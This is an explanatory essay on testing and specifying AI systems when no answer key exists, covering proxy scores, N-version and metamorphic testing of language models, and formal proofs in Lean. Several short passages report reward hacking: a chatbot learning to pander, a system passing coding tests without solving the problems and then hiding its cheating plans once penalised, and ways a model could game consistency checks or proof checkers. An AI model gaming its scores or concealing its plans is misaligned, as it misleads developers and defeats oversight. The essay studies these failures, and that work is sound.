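# Correctness without a reference output: specifying and checking what a learned system should do when its goal is unknown or ill-defined

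## What it means to have no reference output

People usually test a machine learning system by comparing its outputs with reference outputs, which are answers that somebody worked out beforehand. If a bank buys a program that reads the amounts on handwritten cheques, staff can type in the amounts from ten thousand old cheques, run the program on the same images and count the disagreements. If the bank also wants a program to write the farewell speech for a retiring branch manager, nobody has a correct speech to compare the output with. Staff could collect a hundred old speeches, but a new speech that resembled none of them might well be better than all of them, and a word-for-word copy of an old one would be useless. Much of what people now ask of AI systems is more like writing the speech than reading the cheques, including advice, summaries, research and software for a customer who is vague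 about what the software is for.

A specification is any statement of what a system should do, whether it is a formula, a paragraph of plain English or a set of examples that implies one. In software testing, an oracle is a mechanism that determines whether an output is correct. The cheque reader has a simple oracle, which checks whether the output matches the typed amount. The speech has no oracle, although a speech that gets the manager's name wrong is clearly bad. The bank therefore uses a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quality it wants. It could time the applause, or ask the head of personnel for a mark out of ten. The head of personnel would then be the judge, the person or, now often, the model whose verdict on an output serves as the proxy.

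*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety by Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and colleagues, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system ..."). Validation means ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). The cheque reader could match every typed amount and still fail validation if the bank needed a program that also caught forged signatures. Reference outputs make verification easy but don't help with validation, because they assume someone has already decided what task the system should do.

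### Simon's well-structured problem

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) gives a still useful account of what the cheque has that the speech lacks. Its author, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought a formal definition of a well-structured problem was impossible. He instead listed six characteristics and said that a problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them. The first, which matters most here, is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanisable process for applying it. The next three require that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between, the moves from one state to another, and any knowledge it may gain on the way. The fifth requires the solver's model of the world to be completely accurate if the problem involves acting on the world. The sixth is that all of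 this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

The opening condition requires both a definite criterion and a mechanical way to apply it, and a task can satisfy either half without the other. Timing the applause after a speech is mechanical, but long applause is not the criterion for a good speech. Chess has a
criterion but no practical way to apply it. Simon observed that "best move" is well defined in principle, but no machine can follow every line of play to the end, so a chess program maximises an approximate evaluation function instead. The move with the highest value may still be far from the move that wins. Programs now play far better than any person by much the same substitution, so a substitute that is wrong in principle can still work very well in practice. Discovering proofs in formal logic fully meets the condition, because a mechanical proof checker can test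 any proposed proof. Simon found that even this task is less well structured than it looks, since a solver may succeed only by bringing in ideas from outside the space in which the problem was first set.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a budget and the size of the family or the number of rooms. Further discussion brings out more, but the goals are still quite incomplete when it ends. At the start there is no definite criterion for testing a design, and no mechanical process for applying one. Nor can anyone list the possible designs in advance, since they might include geodesic domes and materials such as ice or camel hides.

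Architects nevertheless design houses, and Simon explains that they give the problem structure as they work. They divide "house" into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. By the time the architect reaches the heating, memory and handbooks supply the requirements, such as keeping the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside, given walls that lose a certain amount of heat per hour, per square foot, per degree. This subproblem has a criterion and a way to apply it. The heat lost through the walls each hour is that rate times the wall area times the 75-degree temperature difference, so the architect can check whether a heating system makes up the loss. Simon calls the whole process well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

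Simon generalized from this that problems as the world presents them are ill structured, and become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". He conceded that a great deal of effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But he and his collaborator Allen Newell argued that preparation still leaves the solver substantial work. Otherwise, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first one a problem, because they would already have the representation for the rest.

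Simon wanted to show that AI would need no new kind of method to work on ill-structured problems, and he was optimistic about that. His account is less encouraging for someone who has to check the result, because whoever prepares a problem chooses the criterion and may choose one that is definite and wrong. Simon described how this happens to architects. A finished design may satisfy every requirement the architect thinks of when testing it, yet violate one that the architect imposed and satisfied earlier but then forgot. Other requirements never come to mind at all, as with Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked.

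### Four reasons for a missing answer

An answer key can be missing for several reasons, and they call for different substitutes.

A right answer may exist without anyone knowing it. Engineers write a program to compute the stresses in a new bridge because they cannot work them out by hand. The equations determine which figures are correct, but the engineers have no known correct figures to compare with the program's. The software researcher Elaine Weyuker called such programs non-testable.

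In other cases a check exists but takes too much computation or time. Chess is one example. Another is the question of which of two pension plans will leave a family better off, which could be settled by waiting thirty years. Simon's sixth condition covers these cases. What counts as "practicable" depends on the solver's computing power and, he added, patience, so a task can leave this group when checking it takes less computation or time.

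People can also apply some standards that they cannot write down. A native speaker can hear that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to state the rule. A client rejects three sketches of a house and accepts the fourth, but could not have described the fourth beforehand. Programmers have no rule to turn into code in these cases, so checking each output takes a person's attention.

Finally, people may not have settled what they want, or may want different things. The client may not know yet whether the house should have one storey or two, and her husband may want something different. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a single person's preferences as changeable, dependent on context and sometimes self-contradictory. It calls disagreement between people about how AI systems should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but says institutions such as voting can manage it in ways people accept.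 Simon's paper gives an older example, Sir Oswyn Murray's description of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments had a hand in the final arrangements. Their requirements overlapped, and they settled the conflicts in round-table conferences by choosing the compromises that would least impair the ship. No one could have written down the full standard for that ship beforehand, because the conferences produced part of it. AI safety researchers use the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree.

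A single task may fall under more than one of these headings. When a house is being designed, for example, it will take a few winters of rain to find out whether the roof is sound, the client will recognize the right façade on seeing it, and the number of storeys is still under discussion. A judge who marks the drawings out of ten combines all three issues in one score.

### The standard and the substitute score

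Let x be the input to a system and y its output. Let V(x, y) score the output by the standard people actually want it to meet, and let J(x, y) be a substitute score that we can compute or collect. For the cheque reader, V is 1 when y is the true amount on cheque x and 0 otherwise, while J is 1 when y equals the amount the typist entered and 0 otherwise. V and J differ only where the typist made a mistake. For the speech, J might be the mark from the head of personnel, and V is whatever the bank hoped that mark would measure.

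This notation distinguishes the reasons an answer can be missing. For the bridge, V is a definite function, but nobody knows which y scores well on it. For the pension plan, V could be computed, but doing so would take more resources than anyone will commit. For the sketches, a person can report V(x, y) for a particular y but cannot supply the formula. Where people disagree, each person has their own V (V₁, V₂ and so on), and an average of these may be a standard that none of them holds. Where a person has yet to decide, even V₁ is incomplete, and the size of the error J − V is undefined until somebody settles the matter.

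When J is the working specification, verifying a system means checking that its outputs score well on J, and validating it largely means checking whether J tracks V.

Everything so far applies whether J is used to measure a system or to train it, but the two uses place very different demands on J. Suppose a request x has 1,000 possible replies. On 990 of them J equals V exactly, and none of these scores above 8 out of 10. On the other ten, J is 10 and V is 2, perhaps because these replies flatter the judge. Someone who uses J to measure a system that picks replies at random will hardly notice the flaw, because J is right 99% of the time and overstates quality by an average of only 0.08 points. But a training process that finds the reply with the highest J will select one of the ten bad replies, with a V of 2, even though a reply worth 8 may have been available. J's 99% accuracy across all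 replies doesn't carry over to the replies that training selects.

A short derivation gives the general form. Write y* for the output that is best by V and ŷ for the output that is best by J, with both scores on the same scale. The quality lost by choosing ŷ is V(x, y*) − V(x, ŷ). Since J(x, ŷ) is at least as large as J(x, y*), it follows that

V(x, y*) − V(x, ŷ) ≤ [V(x, y*) − J(x, y*)] + [J(x, ŷ) − V(x, ŷ)].

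The first bracket is how much J underrates the best output, and the second is how much J overrates the output the search picked. J's average error over typical outputs does not appear anywhere. A tester can measure that average carefully and still learn little about either bracket, because y* is unknown and ŷ does not exist until the search has run.

Real training is a weaker search than this, because it adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to make outputs with a high J more likely and never inspects every possible output. If J and V mostly rise together, training on J can improve what people wanted, sometimes for a long time. The danger grows with the strength of the search and the number of outputs on which J is badly wrong. Song and colleagues give examples in *The Singapore Consensus*. Training a chatbot to say things that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions.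 One AI system looked for weaknesses in how its developer scored its programming work and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. When its developer trained it to avoid planning such cheating, it learned to disguise its plans instead of giving them up. The correction had also become a substitute score, since it rewarded the system for showing no plans to cheat, whether or not it still cheated.

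### When examples replace the program

Even without machine learning, software specifications are often incomplete and customers change their minds. Learning makes the problem sharper because data, rather than instructions, essentially determine how the system behaves. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, railway and car industries, draws this contrast between learned components and classical algorithms. It lists "specifiability" as one of the seven main challenges that machine learning poses for certification, the process of showing that a system is fit for uses on which lives depend.

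Delseny and colleagues confine themselves to supervised learning, in which a system receives labelled examples (input xᵢ with the right decision uᵢ) and adjusts the parameters of a function to bring it as close as possible to a target function. They list three kinds of error. Approximation error is the distance between the target function and the nearest function that the chosen type of model can express. Estimation error arises because the training examples are only a sample, so the best function for the sample differs from that nearest one. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may stop short of the best function for the sample. All three definitions depend on a target function that is unknown but is assumed to exist and to produce the labels. This assumption is reasonable for the cheque reader, but there may be no such function for the farewell speech. A low error on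 a collection of past speeches would then measure only closeness to that collection.

The examples also contain decisions that nobody wrote down. On some old cheques the amount in words will differ from the amount in figures, and each typist will have followed some rule for these, or none. A programmer writing a cheque reader by hand would ask the bank which amount to use and put the answer in a line of code that an auditor could read. A cheque reader trained on the examples learns whatever the typists did, so the dataset is in effect the specification, spread over ten thousand images. Some systems learn from a score instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system acts and adjusts itself to obtain more reward. The score is then the specification, even in cases where its designer never considered what it would reward.

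A human programmer also works from an incomplete specification, but fills the gaps with common sense or asks the customer. A training process fills them with whatever fits the examples or raises the score. Large language models reduce this difference somewhat, because they have learned a good deal of common sense from text and can ask questions, but whether they ask when they should still depends on what their training rewarded.

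### Verifiable and open-ended tasks in 2026

If a good J makes training effective and a poor one makes it risky, AI systems should improve fastest on tasks where a quick, automatic check comes close to V. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports something similar, "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". The paper discusses how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. It notes that most evaluations of that progress use tasks on which success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly on those tasks.

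Their evidence for the open-ended side comes largely from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters gave AI agents the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and further computing credits. The agents did all of the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. The overall scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Reviewers objected that the choices of data and experiment were unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

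Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose judges who had spent months on the research question. They had reason to distrust conference peer review, the usual proxy for research quality. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Authors who have worked on a question for months are better-informed judges, but there are few of them, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may prefer their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge these limitations in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, along with the sample of two and the fact that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement.

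A missing check may not explain the failure. The agents could consult AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So they had a usable J during the work, and a better one would not obviously have saved these two papers. The agents may have been poor at acting on criticism because their earlier training lacked such a score, but this kind of experiment cannot show that.

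The word "growing" requires evidence about trends, which is harder to get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added open-ended tasks to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. But some newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, now reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models are therefore improving on open-ended tasks too. Their pace is difficult to compare with progress on verifiable tasks, because METR can grade a checkable task's difficulty by how long a person takes to finish it and let a program count the successes,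 whereas "borderline above the bar" is a judge's verdict. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

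## Programs whose right answer nobody knows: testing by consistency

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker describes an accounting program that reported a company's assets as $300. A tester can reject that figure as implausibly low without knowing the correct one. Software testers call this kind of check a partial oracle because it catches only some wrong outputs. It would have accepted a report of $4.1 million even if the true figure was $4.3 million.

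Weyuker's term "non-testable" covers programs that have no oracle and programs whose output would take extraordinary effort to judge. She described three classes. People write some programs to find answers they do not have, such as the stresses in the engineers' bridge. Other programs produce more output than anyone can realistically check. In the third class, the testers have misunderstood the problem, so they wrongly believe they have an oracle and test against the wrong specification. For example, a payroll tester who thinks overtime starts after 40 hours, when the contract says 38, will fail correct payslips and pass incorrect ones.

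One of Weyuker's examples shows how far a partial oracle can go. A tester wants to check a sine program's output for 42° without looking up the value, but remembers that sin 30° is 0.5 and sin 45° is 0.7071. The sine rises all the way from 0° to 90°, so sin 42° must be below 0.7071. The curve also bends downwards over that range, so it lies above the straight line joining any two of its points. Since 42° is 12/15 of the way from 30° to 45°, the height of the line there is

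0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) = 0.6657.

Any output outside the range from 0.6657 to 0.7071 is therefore wrong. This check catches a program that takes 42 to be in radians (−0.9165) and one that returns the cosine (0.7431), but not one that reads the next row of a table and returns sin 43° (0.6820). It also does not reliably catch the common mistake of using too few terms when computing the sine from the series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, with x in radians. A program that stops after one term returns 0.7330, which fails, but one that stops after two returns 0.6674, which passes although the true value is 0.6691.

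### A second program as the oracle

Weyuker and Martin Davis also described the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to the same specification. The tester runs both programs on the same input and investigates any difference. Patel and Hierons call this N-version testing in *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems*. Their review of 137 papers found four other families of technique. Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs. Assertions are conditions that must hold while a program runs. Machine learning oracles are models trained to predict the right output, and statistical tests check the distribution of outputs from a program that behaves randomly.

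Comparing two programs cannot reveal a mistake that produces the same wrong output in both, so the usual advice is to have separate teams write them. By the 1980s engineers were relying on that separation. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and several authors argued that testers could accept any output that two versions agreed on instead of working out the right answer.

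Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

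Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If version i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations too many. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

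Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on the same 323 and on 613 others. If the versions had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 inputs. The experiment did not record whether their wrong outputs matched, and comparing the versions would reveal a shared failure only if the outputs differed. If the outputs always matched, a tester using version 20 to check version 8 would have seen 613 disagreements, all on inputs where version 8 was right, and missed all 323 of version 8's failures.

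Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's problems. They suggested that some parts of a task may be harder for everyone, and in a questionnaire the students named similar parts as the hardest. They cautioned that the experiment covered only one application, and that several versions might still be better than one even if the gain was smaller than theory predicted.

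### Whether language models share mistakes

Pseudo-oracles used to take a lot of work because somebody had to write the program twice. A language model can now write the second version with little human effort, so a pseudo-oracle's usefulness depends mainly on whether the two versions make the same mistakes.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. If the versions failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on about 115 of the inputs, but this happened on 429.

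The most common mistake was geometric. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, while the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius is 3, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points do not fit. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing versions written in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

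Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that several versions are useful. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 when three versions voted. But one program had 10,469 failures, and without it the single-version mean would be about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by twelve models fail independently on 224 programming-contest problems. If two versions of a program fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share about FᵢFⱼ/T failures. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was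 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five versions came from the same model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, so using a different model is a better way to get an independent check than changing the prompt.

Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but they counted tests that both programs failed rather than identical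 wrong answers. Some of the accurate models' shared errors may also have been right answers to questions with a mistaken key. Identical wrong answers matter more for a pseudo-oracle because comparing outputs cannot detect them.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose wrong options at random, they are both right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on a right answer for 72% of questions and on a wrong one for 7.2%, so 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Agreement is similarly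 weaker evidence when people check formal specifications by comparing several models' versions, or when several safety assessments of one system overlook the same kind of problem.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the key were marked correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because some of their correct answers were marked wrong where the key was mistaken.

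### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, and Meta, NASA and Google have all used it, according to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. A metamorphic relation is a statement of what should follow from what. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it for a program f and inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with n at least 2, as

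Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must hold between the outputs whenever Rᵢ holds. If Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not, at least one output is wrong, but the test does not show which.

For the sine program, Rᵢ could be x₂ = 180° − x₁ and Rₒ could be f(x₂) = f(x₁), because an angle and its supplement have the same sine. The program that stops after two terms of the series fails this test because it returns 0.6674 for 42° and 0.0798 for 138°, even though its answer for 42° falls within Weyuker's range. A program that returned twice the sine would satisfy the relation at every angle, but its answer for 42° would be 1.3383, far outside the range. The two checks catch different mistakes, and neither requires knowing the true value.

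Researchers were applying such relations to simple machine learning classifiers by the late 2000s. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, labels a new case by finding the most similar training examples. Shuffling the training examples should not change its predictions, except where there are ties. If it does, the program has a fault, even if nobody knows the correct labels for the new cases.

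Language models take text as input, so the relations usually concern wording. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a testing tool and work through a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The source input is a short passage, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", with a question about which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it cannot answer.
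2. The tool makes a follow-up input by adding random spaces to the text.
3. The relation requires the two answers to be the same, since extra spaces do not change the meaning.
4. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up. The answers differ, so the tool reports a violation.

Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct, arguing that cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. Geologists would object that glaciers carve cirques, but the passage does not mention this, and the model was supposed to rely only on the passage. The test does not depend on which answer is correct, because spaces alone should not change the model's answer.

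### Half a million tests on language models

To see how well this works at scale, Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of them and used these to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, rating the sentiment of a text, identifying the relation between two people or things, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew 1,000 inputs for each task from existing datasets and ran 561,267 tests in all. These models are old by 2026 standards, so the results are more informative about the method than about current systems.

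The average failure rate was 18%, but rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The relation with the highest rate swaps two entities whose relationship is not symmetrical. If the model says A is B's parent, it should say B is A's child after the swap, but it often did not. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate of the three models, at 14%.

Some violations are false alarms. The researchers inspected 937 violations by hand (967 according to the paper's main text) and judged about 60% to be real faults. They took up to three from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations counted no more than one with a few. The 60% is therefore an average over relations, and a team that ran all 36 relations could see a quite different proportion of false alarms.

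False alarms are almost impossible in the sine example, because subtracting an angle from 180° is exact. With text, the most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation of the input. One relation requires the model to give the same answer after a misspelling, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and a reader might not recognise the word. The tool used Hermes 2 for the more complicated transformations, such as paraphrasing, so one of the models under test also generated some of the test inputs.

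Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The tool uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are, and treats them as equivalent if the score is above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the score was too low when one answer was "unknown" and the other was a longer reply with the same meaning. A model may answer "son" when asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, and "successor" when the question is reworded. Both answers are acceptable, but the test reports a failure.

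A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the changed input. Cho and colleagues therefore reran all 99,099 violations nine more times. Only 28% recurred in every run, but 62% recurred in more than half of the ten. Repetition does not remove the false alarms that occur when the tool garbles the question, because the garbling affects every run. These false alarms were the most persistent.

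### What a pass proves

The datasets in this study came with reference outputs, so the researchers could check how often the model passed the metamorphic test with a wrong source answer, which a tester normally cannot do. This happened in about 27% of all tests. In another 53%, the model passed and its source answer was right. So about a third of the passes involved a wrong source answer.

The table shows, for each task, how often the source answer disagreed with the reference output, first among tests that the models passed and then among tests they failed. The percentages are calculated from Cho and colleagues' rounded figures, so differences of a few points mean little.

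| Task | Source answer wrong, among passes | Source answer wrong, among violations |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 25% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 28% | 32% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 19% |
| Relation between two entities | 86% | 88% |

Within each task, then, passing the test was almost no evidence that the original answer was right. The very high figures for relations between entities are partly due to datasets that accept only one answer when several are correct, but the other tasks show the same pattern. A model that has misunderstood a passage will often misunderstand a paraphrase of it in the same way, and a model that answered the original correctly may fail the test because it gets only the follow-up input wrong. The tests measure stability, which users have reason to care about, rather than accuracy.

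A system could become more consistent by getting worse. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would satisfy every relation that requires the same answer twice. The tests would expose it only if they included relations that require the answer to change, for instance when "not" is added to the question. Training a model on its pass rate could teach it such a shortcut.

Someone therefore has to decide which relations a correct system must satisfy for each task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of a system that labels film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the label unchanged. If the system gives scores, the second sentence should probably score higher, so a test that requires equal scores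 could raise a false alarm. Cho and colleagues found such false alarms when they replaced words with supposed synonyms in sentiment tests. A tester who required equal scores would be in Weyuker's third class, confidently checking the system against the wrong specification.

Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations specific to their own system and watch whether the failure rate rises after a change to the model or the prompt. This is sensible because false alarms that occur equally often before and after the change do not affect the comparison. The method helps less with the bank's farewell speech. The bank could check that changing the manager's name in the request changes the name throughout the speech and leaves the dates of employment alone, but a dull speech would pass that check.

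## Machine-checked mathematics: whether the right statement was proved

Simon's example of a task with a mechanical test was proof in formal logic. Lean, a free program that Leo de Moura developed at Microsoft in 2013, applies that test to modern mathematics. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows logically from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. This requires no reference proof, since any valid proof will do. Lean is also stronger than a partial oracle, because it can show that a proof is right. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem someone meant to prove.

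On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to learn Lean. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

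### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena post gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean's ℕ includes 0, although many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1. Setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, meaning Lean accepts it as well-formed, because people need to be able to write down statements before they know whether they are true.

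The repair is to require a and b to be at least 1:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, a ≥ 1 → b ≥ 1 → n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Ruling out only the case where all three numbers are zero would still allow solutions such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³. No extra condition on c is needed, because the sum of two positive powers is positive.

This mistake would block any attempt at a proof, since Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the translator wrote "there exist" instead of "for all", so that the statement required only some a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for each n. Taking a = b = c = 1 proves it, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1, and Lean would accept the proof. If an AI system writes the statements itself and its training rewards it whenever Lean accepts its work, the training will favour mistakes of this kind.

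### Checking a Lean repository

Xena recommends first checking whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell by reading it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. It had described the code as formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

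Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls that an impressive achievement, but it is not the full conjecture. A reader who saw the paper next to the Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the full conjecture.

Reading the statement can also be a large job. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers and powers, which Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, but it lacks many of the concepts that research mathematicians use. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because someone first had to define concepts such as the cycle class map. A mistake like the zero in Fermat's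 theorem could be in any of those definitions without changing the last line, which states the conjecture.

The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code. About 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for them was that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If the definition of one sporadic group described something else, a real simple group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if the theorem says only that every finite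 simple group is on the list, it would still be true with extra entries, so the proof would not rule them out.

Someone also has to compile the whole repository, which can be hard. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory compiling the 13 million lines of code. The author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

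A proof can also compile with steps missing. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can add their own axioms. An added axiom that contradicts the others would make every statement provable, so an inspector has to look for both "sorry" and added axioms. Xena saw no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail its tests, but noted that for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests.

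### Why a program cannot certify the translation

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that a program cannot settle whether a formal statement matches the informal one in a mathematics paper. A mechanical comparison needs two formal objects. To compare a formal statement S with an informal question Q, the program would first have to translate Q into a formal statement S′, and somebody would then have to ask whether S′ means the same as Q. Another translation would only repeat the problem, so at some point a person has to judge that a formal statement means what they intended.

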